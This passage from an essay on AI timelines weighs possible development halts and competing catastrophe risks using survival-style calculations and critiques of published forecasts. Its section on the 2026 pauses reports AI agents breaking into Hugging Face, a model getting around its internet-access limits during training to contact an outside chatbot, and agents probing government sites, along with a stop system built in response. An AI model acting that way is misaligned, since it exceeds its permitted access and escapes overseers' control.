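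Klee also thinks AI could come under military control, after which civilians would find it as hard to work on as artillery. He likens the likely pace to that of the F-35 fighter, which he says has been in development for 60 years, though the programme dates from the 1990s. He doesn't discuss the Manhattan Project, a counterexample in which the American army took control of a technology and produced a working bomb in about three years.

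The nuclear case is weaker than Klee suggests. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident, because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than expected. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is still building reactors. Similarly, a slowdown in one country would not prevent strong AI if another capable country carried on. Klee replies that China would follow the West, since its government has often sacrificed growth to protect its control, as in its crackdown on technology companies. But the government might equally decide to keep AI research going under tighter supervision.

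Klee wrote the essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and he argued for 2%. A reader commented on Klee's site that this would require an incident to be about 95% likely before AGI and to cut the chance of AGI by 2043 by about 95%. Klee agreed. Multiplying the two figures gives a reduction of about 90%, from 20% to just under 2%. If both were 50%, the chance would fall by only 25%, to 15%. The argument is a good reason to lower a forecast somewhat, but Klee gives no evidence for figures as high as 95%.

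### Two kinds of plateau

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive for thousands of years if very powerful AI would be dangerous. In two of their answers, AI stops improving before it can threaten humanity's survival, either because of scientific barriers (a "technical plateau") or because of a ban (a "cultural plateau"). They think millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could pose that threat, so either plateau would probably have to begin at or below the level of strong AI.

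Some defenders of a technical plateau argue that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of different abilities rather than a single quantity that can keep growing. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't affect strong AI, which only has to do the work that people already do. The more relevant doubts are whether current methods can produce systems that plan and whether developers will run out of data. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that these problems may matter for the next few decades but hardly for millennia. But a few decades matter a great deal to a forecast about this century, and a forty-year plateau is much more plausible than a permanent one.

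A cultural plateau could happen even if strong AI is possible, but governments would first have to decide what to forbid. They could allow today's systems and ban anything more capable, but that line is blurry. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages clearer still, but both would take away things people already rely on. The longer governments wait, the more of the economy will depend on AI and the harder any of these bans will be.

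Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne then describe three obstacles to agreement:

- People do not agree that AI is an existential threat.
- Companies and governments expect large rewards from building it.
- Even those who think it too dangerous have reason to continue, because their rivals will create the same risk if they stop.

Governments might overcome these obstacles after long reflection (as when they abolished slavery), after AI systems themselves persuade people to stop, or after an accident. The accident would have to be large and clearly the fault of an AI system, and engineers would have to be unable to prevent a repeat with a small change. Many deadly technologies never meet comparable conditions. For example, people still buy cars, even though cars kill more than a million people a year.

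### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which was close to the kind of incident Klee had predicted. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September another OpenAI model got around the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company stopped training its most capable models, its second pause in three months.

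These incidents met one condition for a ban, since they were clearly the fault of AI, but they were small and OpenAI thought it could fix the problem. It resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company also built a central system that can stop any research model within 35 seconds. Engineers normally respond to failures this way, and such fixes make a general ban seem less necessary.

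Anthropic then slowed down without an incident to prompt it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a slower pace and for laws to enforce it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic is also testing a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

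| Measure | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, of part of its training | 2 weeks | Over |
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days | Over |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve the next | 14 days per model | On trial |
| The legally required wait that Amodei proposes | 60–90 days per model, longer if regulators choose | Not law |

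The length of OpenAI's second pause comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

These are delays of weeks or months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, and Anthropic is recovering some of the lost time because its smaller research projects continue. A legal wait of 90 days would cause a longer delay, but ten such waits in a row would add only about two and a half years. Employees also asked for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". If he got it, someone who expected strong AI in 2030 should expect it in 2031 or 2032 instead.

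The people asking for delay don't want a halt either. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. UA.News reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would apply only after strong AI existed.

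Competition also limits how long one company can wait. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic alone stopped for two years, it would lose its position, and somebody else would probably build strong AI at nearly the same time as it would have arrived otherwise.

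One part of Amodei's proposal could lead to a longer halt than he intends. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of any model whose safety and security don't match its abilities. If researchers never learned how to meet that standard for strong AI, a regulator could refuse permission year after year. Congress would have to pass such a law first, and President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. His term ends in January 2029, so his reluctance matters most to forecasts for the next two years.

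China would also have to agree. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Before the leaders' November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

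Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but the talks could still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests a few weeks later. They didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972, and neither gave up its nuclear weapons.

### What would a halt of decades require?

Governments would need to know who was training large models. They could monitor the specialized chips that these models need, which are scarce and extremely hard to manufacture. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the existing proposals for this promising. Governments could also require chips that restrict how their owners use them, or ban the most powerful ones. Controlling chips may be easier now than it will ever be again, because so few companies can make advanced ones. Tracking the millions of chips already sold would be much harder.

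Enough states would also have to take part and keep their word. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it uses so much electricity, but that advantage shrinks as training needs less electricity.

Regulators enforcing a lasting halt would have to keep lowering the amount of computing power they allowed and watch ever smaller organisations, because training keeps getting cheaper. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls at least fourfold a year, so a $10 billion training run would cost about $10 million after five years. A ban would presumably slow this decline by cutting off research money and chip sales. But even if costs fell by only a third each year, the same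 thousandfold drop would take 17 years, and a lasting halt would have to hold for decades.

The ban would also have to survive changes of government, wars and economic crises. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years would be a little over one in three. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, which is closer to what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have in mind, it would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.07%. They admit that none of their examples of restraint has influenced a technology for nearly that long.

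No government is currently trying to meet these requirements, so a halt of decades looks unlikely unless something changes many people's minds at once. An accident much worse than those of 2026 might do that. But the worse the accident has to be, the less likely it is, and one that killed half of humanity would itself be a catastrophe.

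## How do the chances of AI and of catastrophe combine?

Strong AI and severe incapacitation are competing risks, a statistical term for possible events where the first to happen prevents or delays the others. Medical researchers deal with competing risks when they study a slow cancer in old people, many of whom die of something else first.

To find the chance that AI comes first, a forecaster can go through the future year by year. For each year, they multiply the chance that AI would arrive then, if there were no catastrophes, by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. The sum of these products is the answer. In continuous time it becomes an integral:

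P(AI first) = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density for AI arriving t years from now, and S(t) is the chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe. The integral runs from now into the indefinite future. Multiplying f(t) by S(t) assumes that the arrival of AI and the occurrence of a catastrophe are independent.

The integral is easy to solve if both hazard rates are constant. Call them a for AI and c for catastrophe. Then f(t) = a × e^(−at) and S(t) = e^(−ct), so the product is a × e^(−(a+c)t), and its integral is

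P(AI first) = a ÷ (a + c).

If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and catastrophe a 1% chance, AI is three times as likely in any given year, so it comes first about three times out of four. A forecaster's median of m years corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by m, so a median of 24 years implies 2.9% a year.

| Median wait for AI | Catastrophe 0.1% a year | Catastrophe 0.3% a year | Catastrophe 1% a year |
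|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98.6% | 95.9% | 87.4% |
| 24 years | 96.7% | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| 100 years | 87.4% | 69.8% | 40.9% |

A 24-year wait from 2026 ends in 2050, the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Company leaders expect to wait less than ten years, and a firm sceptic might expect to wait 100. The 0.1% hazard is roughly the rate implied by the superforecasters' medians that Hadshar reports, excluding catastrophes caused by AI. The two higher rates allow for the possibility that those forecasters were far too optimistic.

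A tenfold difference in the estimated hazard of catastrophe changes the chance that AI comes first by 11 percentage points for someone with a ten-year median for AI, and by 46 points for someone with a 100-year median. People who expect AI soon can therefore be fairly sure that it will come first without knowing much about nuclear war or pandemics. With a ten-year median, the hazard of catastrophe would have to be 6.9% a year for catastrophe to be as likely as AI to come first. With a 100-year median, 0.7% a year would be enough.

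### Long tails and the chance of never

The chance that AI comes before catastrophe depends on the spread of a forecast as well as its median. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of ten years. One is certain that AI will arrive in exactly ten years. The other thinks there is an even chance that today's methods will succeed in five years, and that otherwise AI will take 150. If catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, the first forecaster should put the chance that AI comes before it at 90%, and the second at 59%. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 99% and 93%. Forecasters who expect AI either during the present build-up or much later should therefore be less confident that it will come before catastrophe than the table's top row suggests.

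The table also assumes that AI will certainly arrive if the world stays intact for long enough. Anyone who doubts this can multiply the result by the chance that strong AI is feasible and that people pursue it until they succeed. If that chance is 90%, the 96.7% in the middle row becomes 87%. This loss of nearly ten points is about three times the loss from a 0.1% hazard of catastrophe. At moderate timelines, a small chance that strong AI is infeasible, or that people will halt the research for good, can therefore lower the result more than all the wars and pandemics in the superforecasters' estimates.

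It is easy to count the same doubt in both the median and the multiplier. To avoid this, the median has to describe only worlds in which AI eventually arrives. Müller and Bostrom's median did, because they left out respondents who answered "never". The expert panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 can't be used as the multiplier, since it already allows for catastrophes and excludes AI that arrives after 2100. A temporary pause should make the median later without changing the multiplier.

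### Garrabrant's warning about "no catastrophe"

Forecasters often ask for AI's date "conditional on no catastrophe happening first". Scott Garrabrant (2018) argues in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* that most people misinterpret this condition. Taken literally, it limits the forecast to those futures of the real world in which AI happens to come before any catastrophe, and AI tends to come early in such futures. People usually imagine a world where catastrophes are impossible and estimate when AI would arrive there, which Garrabrant considers the more useful question.

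In his example, Alice thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if nothing interrupts it. She also thinks that, without AI, an extinction-level nuclear war is certain within the same 100 years and equally likely at any time. The two dates are independent, and whichever event happens first prevents the other. If she ignores war, her median date for AI is 50 years away.

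To find the conditional median, let x be the time as a fraction of the century. The probability density of AI arriving at x is 1, and the chance that war has not yet happened is 1 − x. The probability that AI comes first is the integral of 1 − x from 0 to 1, which is one-half. Dividing 1 − x by one-half gives a conditional density of 2(1 − x), so the chance that AI has arrived by x, given that it comes first, is 1 − (1 − x)². This reaches one-half when x = 1 − 1/√2, or 0.293, so the conditional median is 29.3 years.

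Garrabrant gives 33 years, which is the mean of this distribution, not its median. The conditional chance by then is about 56%. The median is 29 years, which is even further from 50, so the slip doesn't affect his argument.

Alice also has a third date, the one by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived once the possibility of war is included. The unconditional chance that AI has arrived by x is x − x²/2, which reaches one-half only at the end of the century. So Alice could answer "when do you expect AI?" with 29, 50 or 100 years without changing her beliefs.

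The effect is much smaller at realistic hazards. If AI and catastrophe both have constant rates, the conditional median is the ordinary median multiplied by the chance that AI comes first. With an ordinary median of 24 years and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the conditional median is 23.2 years, so a survey respondent who took the condition literally would give a date less than a year earlier than one who didn't. With a hazard of 1% a year, the conditional median falls to 17.8 years.

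Over centuries, the difference between the readings can be large even for modest hazards, as Brian Tomasik's estimate for the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates. He gives a 75% chance of strong AI within 300 years if there are no major disasters. The table shows the chance within 300 years on three readings, assuming that the 75% describes a world without disasters and that AI's hazard is constant.

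| Yearly hazard of catastrophe | If catastrophes were impossible | Among futures where none comes first | In the real world, before any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 1% | 75% | 96% | 31% |

In the bottom row, greater danger raises the literal conditional forecast, because AI arrived quickly in almost all the futures that remain. Quoting the 96% as the chance of getting AI would be badly wrong.

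Garrabrant proposes a different procedure. Alice should imagine a random future and, if it ends in war in year 40, replace it with another random future in which neither AI nor any catastrophe happens before year 40. She repeats this until she reaches a future that ends in AI. One of his readers pointed out that the procedure returns Alice's original 50 years, and that its meaning becomes unclear if the causes of war and of AI are connected in some other way. The reader prefers to ask what Alice would predict if she left war out of her model. That question is easier for a survey respondent to follow, and the answer gives the f(t) used in the competing-risks formula.

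### When one risk changes the other

Strong AI and catastrophe are probably not independent, since weaker AI systems may help people make pathogens or attack computer networks. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year in normal times but 1% a year in the last five years before strong AI. The higher rate adds about 4.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe during those five years. This increase is the same whether strong AI is six years away or sixty, because the dangerous period is always the five years before it arrives.

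The lesson of the first table therefore applies only to some dangers. Short timelines reduce the risk from dangers that accumulate over time, such as accidental nuclear war, but not from those that AI research creates before strong AI is built. For someone with a ten-year median and a 0.1% background hazard, the risk from AI research could easily be the larger of the two.

Rivalry between states can raise both rates. Another of Garrabrant's readers expects military conflict to create incentives for building AI, as it did for early computers. If rivalry doubled both rates, both events would tend to happen sooner, but the chance that AI comes first would stay the same, because a/(a + c) depends only on the ratio of a to c.

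The two effects needn't be equal. With a 24-year median, a rise in the catastrophe hazard from 0.3% to 1% lowers the chance that AI comes first from 90.6% to 74.3%. If the same rivalry also cut the median wait to 12 years, the chance would fall only to 85.2%. But a government that feared losing the race might attack its rival before the rival finished, and then progress in AI would be a cause of the war.

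War could also slow AI by destroying chip factories. The effect on a forecast of AI by a given year would depend on when the war started. In a discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader gave a chance of perhaps 20% that an invasion of Taiwan would make AI by 2043 more likely. The reader thought the chance was higher if the war began by about 2030, presumably because governments would have time to spend heavily on AI and replace the lost factories, and near zero if it began in 2041.

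Uncertainty about the yearly rate of catastrophe slightly raises the estimated chance that AI comes first. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, an average of 1%. With a median of 24 years until AI, the chance that AI comes first is 96.7% at the lower rate and 60.3% at the higher one. The average of those chances is 78.5%, but putting the average rate into the formula gives 74.3%. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average the chances calculated from each possible rate.

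### Setbacks that only cause delay

A setback that only delays AI leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the chance that AI comes first by only about 1%. If the risk is 1% a year, the reduction is almost 10%. The years after a war over Taiwan might well be more dangerous than usual, so treating the lost factories as just a delay in an otherwise normal world could understate the harm.

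One of Garrabrant's readers noticed that when a forecast is conditional on no catastrophe, a worse setback can make the expected date of AI earlier. Suppose AI will take 20 years if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a war that delays it. If the war would delay AI by ten years, the expected date is 23 years away. If it would delay AI by 20 years, the expected date is 26 years away. But if the war would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it, and the expected date is again 20 years away.

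The competing-risks formula avoids the jump only if the forecaster uses the same threshold for severe incapacitation in both inputs. Delays too short to meet that threshold belong in the distribution of dates for AI, and longer ones belong in the hazard of catastrophe. Survey respondents who ignore every "major negative disruption", as instructed, leave out some of both, and nobody knows how much of each.

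### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer the best-known forecast that tries to account for both technical failure and outside shocks. They break the path to "transformative AGI" by 2043 into ten steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
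| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
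| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The forecast of 0.40% is so low mainly because the first five steps together have a 1.1% chance. Of all the factors, the 16% for running costs lowers the forecast most. The factors for regulation, war, pandemics and depressions multiply to 42%, and without them the forecast would rise to only 0.95%. The factors for war, pandemics and depressions alone multiply to 60%, and without those three the forecast would be 0.67%.

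Their target is also harder to reach than strong AI, because it requires machines to do nearly all human work, including physical work, on a large scale and at no more than human cost. In the discussion, Ted Sanders says they would have given higher probabilities for AGI that was merely as smart as humans. Strong AI doesn't need robots, low running costs or a huge expansion of chip production. Multiplying only the first two steps and the five about derailment gives about 9%, a rough guide to what their figures imply for strong AI by 2043.

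Sanders explains that the derailment factors are the odds that wars, pandemics and depressions will not delay AGI beyond 2043. He thinks most of these events would not cause such a delay. The 95% factor for depressions assumes about a 0.5% chance of one each year, or roughly 10% over the period, and implies that about half of them would delay AGI long enough. Together, the factors imply a 40% chance of derailment within 20 years, or about 2.5% a year. That is about 25 times the catastrophe hazard of 0.1% a year, but most of the events Sanders has in mind would fall far short of severe incapacitation.

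The factors also depend on AGI arriving late. Sanders says that he and Ari Allyn-Feuer think AGI is hard, so they expect it near the end of the period if it comes at all, and even a short delay would push it past 2043. If AGI were easy, there would be years to spare. Someone who expects strong AI in 2030 therefore can't use Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's 70% figure for war.

### Does a long product mislead?

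Multiplying the chances of successive steps is valid if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless calls the practice the "multiple-stage fallacy", because people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his example, the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at 75%.

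Yudkowsky identifies three causes: people fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well, they overlook alternative routes that make a stage unnecessary, and they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends the method, which he had used to estimate the chance that someone whose body is frozen after death could be revived. He accepts all three dangers but points out that businesses routinely and fairly successfully multiply probabilities this way to predict how many visitors will become customers. Yudkowsky had cited only two failures, one of them Kaufman's estimate, and Kaufman reasonably asks for more examples before anyone condemns the method.

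Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast illustrates how a preference for middling numbers can lower the total. With ten steps, a forecaster who never goes above 90% can't reach a total above 35%, and a total of 50% requires an average of about 93% per step. So anyone who thinks AGI by 2043 is as likely as not has to give probabilities for individual steps that sound overconfident. Even mild caution at each step can have a large combined effect. Doubling the odds of success at every step, which turns 60% into 75% and 90% into about 95%, raises the total from 0.4% to 3.3%.

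That is an eightfold change, but 3.3% is still low. Raising each of the five technical steps to 90% and leaving the other five unchanged would give 22%. Excessive caution could explain part of the gap between this forecast and the common ones, but critics also need to show that particular steps are badly wrong or unnecessary.

In the same discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that the method treats obstacles as if any one of them would prevent success, when many only make the task harder and success elsewhere can compensate. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the need for cheap computing. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring all five to be above theirs. The true chance is one-half, but the method gives 1 in 32.

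For example, suppose AGI would arrive in 2033 if nothing went wrong, and five independent obstacles each have a 50% chance of delaying it by five years. The chance of no delays is about 3%. But AGI would still arrive by 2043 after two delays, and the chance of two or fewer is 50%.

Sanders replies that he and Allyn-Feuer used conditional probabilities and counted only delays that would push AGI past the deadline. Formally, that answers the objection. In the simple case, the correct factors are 100%, 100%, 87.5%, 79% and 73%, which multiply to 50%. But few people would arrive at those numbers by intuition, since every obstacle looks like a coin toss. To get them right, a forecaster has to track how much time the earlier obstacles have used up. It would be simpler to estimate the delays and add them, as Christiano recommends.

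Some of the conditioning also looks incomplete. A reader points out that a severe depression should be much less likely in a world where AI is already doing much of the work, yet the estimate for depressions starts from roughly the historical rate. The same reader notes that the forecast includes a step for the harm war might do, but none for the chance that war speeds AI up. Both omissions make the total too low.

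Sanders and Christiano agreed that they differed mainly on how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders expected the gains from better software tools to continue fairly smoothly. METR's 2026 finding of faster progress at Anthropic favours Christiano's view, though the size of the effect is disputed.

Long lists can also make a forecast too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite case, in which someone lists many ways an event could happen. If a forecaster names five routes to strong AI, gives each a 30% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But the routes could all fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of computing power. People may also forget to multiply the chances of successive steps. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses this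 alleged tendency. It would lead someone who sees ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, to feel nearly certain that all will succeed, when the true figure is 35%.

Even if the 0.4% were right, whether AI comes before a catastrophe would also depend on the chance of AI after 2043. Spread evenly over 20 years, 0.4% is a chance of 0.02% a year. If that chance never changed and catastrophe had a chance of 0.1% a year, AI would come first only 17% of the time. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute much of the difficulty to the short deadline, so they have reason to expect a higher rate later. If the chance of AI rose to 3% a year after 2043, AI would come first about 95% of the time.
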